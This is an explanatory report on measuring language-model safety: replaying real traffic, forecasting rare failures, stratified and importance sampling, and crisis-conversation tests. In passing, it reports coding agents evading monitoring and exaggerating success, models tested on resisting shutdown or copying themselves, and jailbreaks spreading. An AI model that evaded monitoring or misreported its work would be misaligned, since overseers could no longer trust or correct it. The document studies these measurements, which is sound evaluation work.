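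To measure the difference between two sets of prompts, they used several scores, the most sensitive of which was MAUVE. The calculation starts by converting 1,000 prompts from each set into embeddings, lists of numbers like those Clio uses. It sorts the embeddings into groups and finds each set's share in every group. If P and Q are the two lists of shares, the next step is to form mixtures

R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

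for values of λ between 0 and 1, and to measure how far P and Q are from each mixture. These distances trace a curve, and the area under it is the score. A score near 1 means that the sets are very similar, and a score near 0 means that they have little in common. Random samples from all the English prompts scored 0.96, so chance alone accounts for only a small departure from 1.

For the performance test, Seegmiller and Preum used three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained one copy of each on a set of prompts and their OpenAI replies, and another copy, which they call the oracle, on data that included prompts from the same period, group or place as the test. Both copies answered 100 test prompts for each pairing, and GPT-4o chose the better reply or declared a tie.

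| How training and test prompts differed | Similarity (MAUVE) | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Across all 192 pairings, the models lost 73 per cent of comparisons. GPT-4o recorded only which reply was better, so this figure does not measure how far the quality of their replies fell, and many of the losses may have been narrow.

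The effect of date was modest. Excluding ties, models trained on older prompts lost about 54 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean age made no difference. They tended to lose more often as the time gap grew. However, the oracle's prompts came from every batch up to and including the test batch, so most of them were old as well. An oracle trained only on recent prompts might have won more often.

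The losses across user groups are harder to interpret. Prompts from different groups were slightly more similar than prompts from different dates, yet the models lost twice as often, so the measured shift can't be the whole explanation. Repetition may also contribute, since some heavy users sent the same template many times with small changes. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates, but they sampled individual prompts rather than users, so the oracle could have learned from near-copies of the test prompts. A few prolific people could distort the results for a whole city or state in the same way. Keeping all of a user's prompts on one side of the split would remove the oracle's advantage from these near-copies.

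LENS also changes what a model learns, whereas an outdated test suite only limits what a team can observe about the model. The results are most relevant to a company that trains a small model on its first customers' questions and then expands to new customers or countries. They don't show that a large general assistant would lose as much.

### Misbehaviour rates from week to week

A change in what users ask matters to a safety forecast only if it affects how often the model misbehaves. Williams and colleagues examined weekly rates of misbehavior in ChatGPT for the models before GPT-5.4. The median variation was greater while a single model was in service than between one model and the next. But in the quarter of cases with the largest variation, the bigger changes tended to come with a new model.

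OpenAI updates system prompts and makes other adjustments while a model is in service, and these changes, rather than users, may have caused the weekly variation. The analysis can't separate their effects from those of changes in traffic.

Chance could also contribute, particularly for rare faults. The study had about 200,000 conversations for GPT-5.2 over roughly seven weeks, or about 27,000 a week. A fault with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear about three times in an average week, and could easily appear once one week and five times the next.

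If the variation is real, it affects both the forecast and the measurements used to check it. OpenAI had sampled conversations from long periods to cover more uses and smooth out seasonal changes, but Williams and colleagues now think the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts. They planned to measure GPT-5.4's real rates between 7 and 21 days after its release, and the same forecast might have looked more or less accurate in a different two weeks.

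### Newer collections and coding agents

The larger WildChat release, with 4.8 million conversations, extends to July 2025 and includes newer models such as GPT-4o and o1. An evaluator could estimate the effect of age by replaying its early and late conversations separately. But Hicke and Tomlinson found large spikes in the later data, caused by huge numbers of identical templates for tasks such as translation. They left out everything from September 2024 onwards, so anyone sampling from the full release needs to deal with the same problem.

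Fewer public conversations show a model using tools. *Search Arena* (2025) has 24,000 conversations with models that can search the web. Its prompts are on average about a tenth as long as WildChat's, another sign that the contents of a collection depend heavily on the service that produced it.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) publishes almost 18,000 real coding-agent sessions with about 2 million tool calls. Developers opt in by installing a program that records their sessions. About 69 per cent of the data comes from Claude Code. The collection keeps growing, so it should become outdated more slowly than a fixed one. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines part of this collection with chat histories that other developers had left in public code repositories, for a total of 20,574 sessions.

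Baumann and colleagues cite safety research by Transluce, an AI research organisation, which found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9 per cent of SWE-chat sessions and exaggerated claims of success in 1.8 per cent. These rates are for early adopters working on public code and may differ at companies with private code. The dataset may also be missing sessions that users abandoned. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if another 10 per cent of sessions had been abandoned and scored zero, the average success rating would fall from 73.2 to 65.9 out of 100.

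Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) avoid some of this selection in *AgentLogs* by collecting logs without asking developers to opt in. They gathered 635,886 sessions, including failed ones, by agents on GitHub's cloud platform. These sessions also come only from popular public repositories.

Sessions like those in SWE-chat could help outside evaluators replay coding agents more realistically. The dataset links its sessions and tool results to saved versions of the code, so an evaluator could probably assemble much of what OpenAI gave its tool simulator, except files the developer never saved to the repository.

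Nobody appears to have published a comparison of misbehaviour rates between any of the agentic collections and private traffic. Hicke and Tomlinson compared the kinds of use in WildChat and Copilot but did not measure misbehaviour. Baumann and colleagues compared their Claude Code sessions with Anthropic's published figures. Turns were of broadly similar length, but the agent in their sessions stopped to ask for clarification much less often, in about 3 per cent of turns.

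OpenAI's test of WildChat shows how a developer could fill that gap without releasing any conversations. The developer could replay SWE-chat sessions with a model it has already released, apply the graders it uses on its own traffic, and publish the rates for both the replayed sessions and the real traffic. Even WildChat needs more checks of this kind, because it consists of conversations with OpenAI's models and may predict the behaviour of their successors better than that of Claude or Gemini. Only Anthropic and Google have the traffic needed to check this.

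## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test set

The size of any sample of conversations limits how rare a failure a team can expect to observe. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay of 1 million conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of producing no cases, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten cases daily. By the 3/n rule, a team would need to replay about 30 million conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case, and would have to grade every replay.

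A failure rate of 1 in 10 million can arise in different ways. The model might always fail on an unusual request that one user in 10 million makes. A sample of a million conversations probably doesn't include that request, so generating more replies to the sampled requests won't reveal the failure. Or the model might fail in 1 reply out of 10,000 to a kind of request that makes up 1 conversation in 1,000. The same sample would include about a thousand such requests, and a team could find the fault by generating many replies to each.

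### Forecasting from the riskiest queries in a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, proposed a way to predict a model's behaviour on a large set of queries from a much smaller set. They start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one randomly generated reply to that query shows the behaviour in question. If a model complies with a dangerous request in two of 100 replies, the estimated elicitation probability is 0.02.

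A test with one reply per query would probably record that request as a pass. Elicitation probabilities show how likely each query is to produce a failure, so a team can learn from a test even when it records no failures. The largest probabilities matter most, and they tend to rise with the number of queries, because a larger set is more likely to include a query that is unusually effective at producing the failure.

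To forecast that rise, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which increases with p. They then assume that, among the highest scores, the share S(ψ) of queries scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the small test. In a set of n queries, the top score should be roughly the one that a share 1/n of queries exceed. Setting S equal to 1/n and solving gives

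ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a,

and converting back gives the forecast of the highest elicitation probability, exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³). Making the query ten times rarer reduced the size of the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The straight line implies that each further factor of ten also reduces it by a quarter, to 2.25 for one query in 10,000 and about 1.69 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 2 per cent.

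The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in random samples. For many distributions, the distribution of a large sample's maximum approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel shape, whose upper tail gives this line. They justify the choice partly by analogy with how a model's average error falls during training. This justification isn't a proof, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts were.

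### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments used requests for instructions on making 10 chemical and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. Jones and colleagues gave these queries to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two models' base versions. They then used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for much larger sets.

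They made three kinds of forecast. One was the highest elicitation probability in the larger set. Another was the share of queries above a threshold, such as 0.5, in cases where too few queries in the small set had crossed it to measure that share directly. The third was the chance of at least one harmful reply if the model answers every query once:

1 − Πᵢ (1 − pᵢ).

The chance of at least one failure across many queries can be high even if no single query is likely to cause one. With 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a failure, it is 63 per cent.

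The paper's baseline, the log-normal method, fits a bell curve to all the scores in the small set instead of a line to the top ten. The table converts the paper's average errors into factors, so an error of 10 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Size of larger set | Error, top-ten line | Error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 10,000 to 90,000 | about 50 | about 230 |
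| Share of queries above a threshold | 100,000 | about 6 to 7 | about 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 10,000 to 500,000 | about 20 | about 330 |

The line did much better than the baseline, which depends mostly on ordinary queries and often underestimated the extreme ones. The baseline's estimate of the highest elicitation probability was too low 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the line. Underestimating is more dangerous than overestimating because it may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

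An average error of a factor of 50 is still large. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports that 86 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten, but that figure is for forecasting 90,000 queries from 900. Across the paper's settings, it is 72 per cent. If the average error is a factor of 50, the other 28 per cent of forecasts must be off by an average factor of at least 2,500 or so. Many of those misses probably concerned tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below 0.02.

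Part of the error comes from chance in drawing the small test set. When Jones and colleagues averaged their threshold forecasts over many random test sets, the error fell from a factor of about 6 to about 2.4. A developer with only one test set can't do this, but it could draw several smaller sets from that one and see how much the forecasts differ.

To save computing, Jones and colleagues also based most of these results on the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, which can be calculated without generating a full reply. This measure leaves out replies that give the same information in other ways. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they generated 100 to 500 full replies to each of 10,000 queries and checked for the key word anywhere in the text. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about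 3 when assuming that it would stay at the small set's maximum.

The error is smaller partly because 100 replies can't measure probabilities far below 1 per cent, which limits the range of values. The more useful result for a release decision is that the method predicted 75 per cent of the cases in which the highest elicitation probability was below 0.5 in the small set but above it in the large one. That figure doesn't count false alarms, so it is not the chance that a warning is correct.

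In another experiment, on ordinary product use, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100,000 different system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying its own files elsewhere, including whether it would resist or accept a temporary shutdown for an update. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Developers most need a forecast when no system prompt in the small set has pushed that probability above 0.5. In those cases, the average error was 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the baseline. A model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it would do with real tools.

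None of the experiments came close to 10 million conversations. The larger sets were at most about a thousand times the size of the small ones, because measuring the true answer for millions of queries would have cost too much. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold for billions of queries, but in a related experiment they found that the forecasts tended to be too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

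### Testing risky traffic more heavily

Stratified sampling takes a different approach to rare requests. A team divides traffic into groups, or strata, and tests the risky groups far more heavily than their size would justify. It then weights each group's failure rate by its share of traffic:

r = Σₕ W(h) r(h),

where W(h) is group h's share of traffic and r(h) is its failure rate.

Suppose a filter that takes little compute marks 0.1 per cent of conversations as risky, and the candidate model fails on 0.5 per cent of those. Each million conversations includes 1,000 marked ones, 5 of which lead to a failure. A team that tests 10,000 marked conversations should see about 50 failures. If it drew 10,000 conversations uniformly from all traffic, it should expect 0.05 failures, so it would almost certainly see none.

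The team multiplies 50/10,000 by 0.001 to get the overall rate, which is 5 per million with a margin of error of about 1.4 per million. The filter has to process about 10 million conversations to find 10,000 marked ones, but classifying a conversation with a small model takes much less compute than replaying it with a large model and grading the reply. Without the filter, the team would have to replay and grade all 10 million for the same precision.

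Stratified sampling also reduces false alarms. If the grader wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 good replies, it will raise about one false alarm in the 10,000 marked conversations, alongside 50 real failures. In 10 million unfiltered conversations, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms.

Testing only the conversations that the filter marks misses any failures in the rest of the traffic. Suppose the unmarked traffic contributes another 2 failures per million, which makes the true rate 7. The team will report 5 per million, with a narrow margin of error that doesn't account for the missed failures. Testing 10,000 unmarked conversations as well would help very little, because they should contain only 0.02 failures on average. Finding none would only put an upper bound of about 300 per million on the rate in that group. Lowering the bound to 2 per million would take about 1.5 million tests without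 a failure.

Social media companies have long faced the same difficulty in estimating how often people see content that breaks the rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses machine learning to choose the sample and a language model to label it. Meta publishes a range for common violations, such as 18 to 20 of every 10,000 views. For violations that people see very rarely, it can give only an upper limit.

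Developers of language models must also choose which conversations to test before they know how the new model will reply. A filter based on earlier models' failures can miss new kinds of failure. Calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1, involved ordinary requests for calculations, so a filter for dangerous subjects would have missed them. A team can reduce this risk by using several unrelated filters and keeping a large uniform sample of the traffic they don't mark. Williams and colleagues propose stratified sampling for future versions of OpenAI's replay, but their published forecasts all use uniform samples.

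### Making rare replies common and correcting for it

Even when a team has found a risky query, the model may rarely give a failing reply to it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak text. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its single most likely reply, a grader judged the reply harmful for 1.6 per cent of requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, at least one was judged harmful for 74 per cent of requests. The figure for Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five models, rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

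Some of those hits could be grading errors. If a grader wrongly flagged 1 reply in 10,000, each request would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one false hit in 10,000 replies. The grader seems to have been more accurate than that on Olmo's replies, since a uniform false-alarm rate above about 1 in 50,000 would have flagged more than the 17.9 per cent of requests observed. It may have made more mistakes with other models.

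Generating 10,000 replies to every query is expensive. Angell and colleagues instead made a deliberately less safe copy of each model, generated replies with the copy, and corrected for the difference. Their estimate for a query is

(1/k) Σᵢ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] h(xᵢ).

Here k is the number of replies from the copy, and h is 1 if the grader judges reply xᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise. The original model writes that reply with probability p(xᵢ), and the copy writes it with probability q(xᵢ). This is importance sampling applied to replies instead of requests.

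For example, suppose the copy gives a harmful reply half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those replies. In 500 replies from the copy, about 250 will be harmful, and each counts as 1/5,000. They add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimated rate of 1 in 10,000 for the original. With 500 replies from the original, the team would most likely have seen no harmful replies.

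In practice, weights vary from reply to reply, and the estimate becomes erratic if the two models differ too much. Angell and colleagues therefore blended the copy with the original and searched for the blend that gave the steadiest estimates. Their results generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, each tested with 20 leading questions. In one question, the user said nine-to-five working was outdated and asked whether the model agreed. The reduction in replies was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer than made-up facts.

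This check covers only failures that 10,000 ordinary replies can reveal. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the comparison figure is based on about one harmful reply, and Angell and colleagues left out queries that produced none. Some of their estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion. Nobody could confirm an estimate that low by plain sampling, so the good agreement at higher rates supports it only indirectly.

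Importance sampling can also go wrong with no visible sign. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns about failures that the original model produces but the altered copy almost never does. Suppose half of the original's harmful replies are written as stories, while the copy nearly always answers directly. A sample of 500 replies from the copy will probably contain no stories, and the estimate will be half the true rate. If a story turns up, its weight will be very large and the estimate will jump.

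Other researchers have tried to rely less on a single altered copy. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, measured failure rates in a series of blends between a model and its less safe version, then extrapolated to the original. On one small model, this identified the prompts with rare failures using up to 30 times fewer replies than plain sampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original model. Their method pauses partway through the replies and devotes more computation to those that seem most likely to end in failure.

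Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights, so developers can use it on their own models, but outside evaluators can use it only on open-weight models. Better estimates for individual queries also don't help if the sample omits the request that causes the failure.

### Finding a failure and estimating its rate

Many safety teams search for prompts that cause failures. People or models write prompts, keep the ones that come closest to causing a failure, and change them until one does. A successful search proves that the failure is possible and gives engineers an example to fix. It does not show how often users will encounter the failure, because nobody knows how likely a user is to send that prompt.

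Suppose a search finds 200 prompts that make model A fail and 200 that make model B fail. The prompts for A might resemble questions that thousands of people ask every day, while those for B might be strings of symbols that nobody would type by accident. Despite the equal counts, the models' failure rates in real use could differ by a factor of a million.

Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and can miss common ones by changing the wrong part of the prompt or getting stuck on a mediocre attack. An unsuccessful search therefore gives no upper limit on the failure rate, unlike a random sample that contains no failures.

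Repeated sampling can help a team find failures or estimate how often they occur, depending on how the team chooses the prompts. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes how to choose, from prompts that have passed a few trials, which ones to sample more under a fixed budget. This should find more failures than sampling all the prompts equally. However, the share of failures among the chosen prompts would overstate the rate for the whole set unless the team corrected for how it chose them.

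The same distinction applies to Jones and colleagues' forecasts. A model wrote their dangerous queries to extract information, so the forecasts describe what would happen if users sent thousands more queries from the same generator. Estimating the failure rate in public use would require knowing how often people send such queries and how closely theirs resemble the generated ones. Pernice and Aranguri add that the straight line may reflect the variety of prompts in the set more than the randomness of the model's replies. If so, a differently written set could give a different line for the same model.

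### When future queries differ from the sample

All the estimates of user-facing rates depend on future queries resembling the sampled ones. Jones and colleagues assumed this throughout and drew the small and large sets from the same source, so their experiments varied the number of queries but not their distribution. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that people may use new models in new settings.

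Angell and colleagues found that small differences in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. They had the model Grok 3 rewrite 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective at drawing harmful replies. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, rose from about 1 in a million to 19 per cent with the most effective rewording. The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high, but ordinary sampling confirmed the general effect. With 100 replies per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11 per cent of the original requests and 61 per cent of the most effective rewordings.

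They then used these rewordings to test a forecast for unseen queries. If F(τ) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

They estimated F from a random 30 per cent of the 7,725 rewordings, and the forecasts closely matched the other 70 per cent. This is an easy test, because rewordings of nearly every request appeared on both sides of the split. Putting all 25 rewordings of a request on the same side would test whether the forecast works for new requests as well as new wordings. Unlike Jones and colleagues' line, this calculation also assigns zero probability to any query worse than the worst one in the sample.

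The rates of rare failures are particularly sensitive to changes in traffic because so few conversations produce them. Suppose a model fails in 5 of every million conversations, and then a jailbreak that works half the time spreads online until 10 in every million conversations use it. That adds 5 failures per million and doubles the rate. The same change would not noticeably affect the rate of a failure that already occurs in 5 per cent of conversations.

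If some requests fail half the time and others never do, the error limit based on total variation distance guarantees an error below 5 per million only when the distance is below 0.00001. Copilot's traffic changed by at least 0.168 in six months. Most changes in traffic are unrelated to the requests that fail, so the actual error would usually be much smaller than this worst case, but that isn't guaranteed.

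In OpenAI's replays, changes in users' conversations were not the main cause of the largest forecast errors, which is some reassurance for more common faults. But those faults mostly occurred at least once in 100,000 replies, and a fault a hundred times rarer could depend on a handful of users. Williams and colleagues also warn that if a new ability introduces a rare failure that old conversations don't trigger, stratified sampling of those conversations won't reveal it.

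A developer with dated logs could test the assumption by fitting a forecast to January's traffic, using it to predict the highest elicitation probability in March's, and comparing the error with that of a forecast for held-out January traffic. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic after release and refitting the line as new queries arrive. A sudden rise could alert the developer to a new kind of query before the model has given a harmful reply to it.

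## Testing conversations about suicide and mental health crises

People in a mental health crisis send a tiny share of ChatGPT's messages, but a bad reply to one of them could contribute to a death. A California court has combined lawsuits over such cases into one proceeding, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). OpenAI has published more than most developers about how common these conversations are and how it tests its models on them.

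### How many people show signs of a crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often users show three kinds of warning sign. The numbers of people below assume about 800 million weekly users, the figure The Decoder used at the time.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
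| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the total is less than the sum of the rows. In the suicide row, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. By September 2026 ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the shares hadn't changed, about 700,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.5 million would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

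OpenAI warns that these estimates could change materially, because small differences in measurement matter a great deal when the signs are so rare. The true share of such messages is

flagged share × precision / recall,

where precision is the proportion of flagged messages that really show the sign, and recall is the proportion of real cases that the system flags. Suppose the system flags 20 messages in 100,000 and 8 of them are real. If recall is 80 per cent, the true number is 10, but if recall is 40 per cent, it is 20. Recall is hard to measure because someone has to find the cases that the system missed. Even in the 80 per cent example, a reviewer would have to read about 50,000 unflagged messages to find one.

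At these rates, a random sample of 10,000 messages would include about five with signs of suicidal thoughts and about one with signs of psychosis or mania. Collecting 1,000 messages with signs of psychosis or mania would take a random sample of about 10 million.

### Written definitions and clinicians' judgements

OpenAI first writes guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the warning signs and what good and bad replies look like. The guide to emotional reliance, for example, distinguishes healthy use from an exclusive attachment that harms a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. In one of OpenAI's published examples, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The desired reply takes the fear seriously but says clearly that no aircraft can do this. Outside experts review the definitions, and OpenAI uses them to train and grade the model.

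More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped by writing ideal replies, rating the models' replies or advising on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared more than 1,800 replies from the new GPT-5 and older models. They agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

That agreement is weaker than it looks, because two people would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If each clinician called half of the replies desirable, chance alone would produce 50 per cent agreement, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each called 80 per cent desirable, chance agreement would be 68 per cent and kappa only about 0.1 to 0.3. OpenAI doesn't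 report what share the clinicians called desirable. Because experts disagree, an automated grader trained to follow one expert's standard could mark as correct many replies that another expert would reject.

### Scores on difficult conversations

For each of the three areas, OpenAI built an automated test from more than 1,000 difficult conversations and used it to compare the 15 August 2025 version of GPT-5 with an update released on 3 October. The percentage drops in test failures come from the published scores.

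| Measure | Psychosis, mania and delusions | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable replies, August version | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Acceptable replies, October version | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fall in failures on the test | about 90% | about 61% | about 95% |
| Estimated fall in failures in recent traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

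OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that staff built the tests around cases that existing models handled badly. The August version's score of 27 per cent therefore does not mean that it failed 73 per cent of people with signs of psychosis. If 2 in every 100 conversations about psychosis were as hard as those in the test, and the model failed on 73 per cent of these and 1 per cent of the others, it would fail in about 2.4 per cent of all conversations about psychosis.

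The improvement may not carry over to users either. Tests built from an old model's failures concentrate on that model's weak points, and a new model may fail elsewhere. This could be one reason failures related to psychosis fell by 90 per cent on the test but only 65 per cent in traffic. On two self-harm tests that OpenAI already used before the update, failures fell by less than half.

OpenAI's October 2025 figures for traffic also show only relative changes, so a fall of 65 per cent could be from 10 per cent of replies to 3.5 per cent or from 1 per cent to 0.35 per cent. Its later replays of real conversations did produce absolute forecasts for mental health.

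### Why a model can fail after many turns

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published two months before these results, acknowledged that the company's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions their intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI attributes this to parts of the model's safety training degrading as a conversation gets longer.

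Length also matters because something the user said forty messages earlier can make an ordinary request dangerous, and the model has to connect the two. A long conversation gives the model more chances to fail as well. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models were more than 95 per cent reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations, but did not say whether this was per reply or per conversation. If each reply had an independent 95 per cent chance of being acceptable, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one unacceptable reply.

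Warning signs can also be spread over separate chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry relevant facts from one chat to another for a limited time. In tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, the changes improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39 per cent across several chats and by 50 per cent within a single long conversation. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying scores, so the 50 per cent could be a rise from 20 to 30 or from 60 to 90.

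Tests may need to cover accounts with different histories. Researchers at Common Sense Media, a nonprofit, spent up to an hour discussing suicidal thoughts and self-harm from new teenage accounts linked to a parent's. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'* reports that these conversations triggered no alert to parents, but that older accounts with weeks of relevant conversations eventually triggered one. ChatGPT also failed to direct the supposed teenagers to help in more than 25 per cent of the situations that experts had designed to require it. WHYY's *Report says new ChatGPT teen mode poses ‘unacceptable risk’ to youth safety* reports that OpenAI disputes the findings and has suggested that the tests may have taken place before all the parental controls were active.

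### The same five signs, together or spread out

*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether models notice distress that emerges gradually. The researchers worked with three community mental health support workers in London, who help people with practical tasks and have to judge when several small worries add up to a serious one.

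The researchers scripted 21 everyday messages in which a user asks for help with things like replying to a friend or cooking with the food in the house. They made nine scenarios by adding five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse at one of three levels of severity. The signs of depression included poor sleep, poor appetite and withdrawing from other people. In one version, all five signs appeared in message 21, and in the other they appeared one at a time, in messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21.

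Two of the support workers independently set the weakest acceptable reply for each scenario, from gently suggesting support to putting the user's safety before the task. They agreed in 15 of 18 cases, and the researchers used the lower standard where they differed. A model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded each reply to message 21. Across more than 7,400 conversations, including some with no signs of distress, the six models gave these results:

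| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out | Suggested any support, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |

Both versions had 21 turns, so the difference comes from spreading out the signs rather than from length. Peart and colleagues cite a separate experiment that bears more directly on length. Kalinich and colleagues inserted statements into therapy transcripts after 0 to 200 turns, and models flagged suicidal thoughts less reliably the later they appeared. The two experiments support OpenAI's account that long conversations are harder, and also show that a model can miss signs that are individually mild.

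The 3 per cent for GPT-5.5 needs careful interpretation. The grader scored only the reply to message 21, so a model that had suggested seeing a doctor at message 11 got no credit for it. Repeating the advice might annoy someone who had ignored it. The researchers tested the models through the API with reasoning turned off and no system prompt, so the results don't reflect ChatGPT's safety summaries or other safeguards. The grader and the two best models are all from Anthropic, but one researcher graded 80 replies and agreed closely with the grader, so bias is unlikely to explain such large differences.

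Transluce published a much larger independent evaluation in August 2026. It tested 77 model versions from several companies in over 50,000 simulated conversations, which averaged about 20 messages each. Newer models responded much better to people in obvious crisis, which agrees with OpenAI's account of its progress. They still sometimes struggled when the signs were less clear, as in creative writing and role-play about suicide.

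### Simulated users and real distress

In a fixed conversation, the user's next message stays the same whatever the model says, so if the model asks whether the user is safe, the next message may not answer the question. OpenAI therefore also uses another model to play a distressed user who responds to each reply. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the company grades every reply in these conversations, not only the last one, and makes the simulated users deliberately difficult.

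The August 2026 update to ChatGPT shows that test results can be hard to interpret. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the rate of bad replies in simulated self-harm conversations rose from 3.3 per cent with the previous model to 9.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI saw no increase when it tried the model with real users. It released the update and said it would investigate the difference.

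OpenAI probably had enough real conversations to detect a rise in failures. If the model failed on 1 per cent of messages with signs of suicidal thoughts and the rate tripled, OpenAI would need about 770 such messages from each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. Such messages make up 0.05 per cent of traffic, so this would take about 1.5 million messages per version, which ChatGPT could easily supply. Simulated and real results may have differed because the simulated users pushed the model in ways that few people do, because safeguards outside the model stopped the bad replies, or because the graders missed real failures when users expressed distress less clearly than the simulated users did.

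The last possibility is plausible because simulated users tend to explain themselves more fully than real ones. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compared 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M with simulations of the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2 averaged 659 when told to act as a human user, and 2,102 when given a detailed persona. In general, the simulated users also revealed more about their lives and gave the assistant more positive feedback. A simulated person in distress might state plainly what a real person would only hint at, which would make the test too easy.

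UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, behaved more like real users in most respects. However, only 62 of the 1,000 conversations were about mental health, and the ones from WildChat excluded any flagged as toxic, so the study contains little evidence about people in crisis. Transluce tried to make its simulations more realistic by using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people seek mental health support from their models, but most outside evaluators don't have access to such information.

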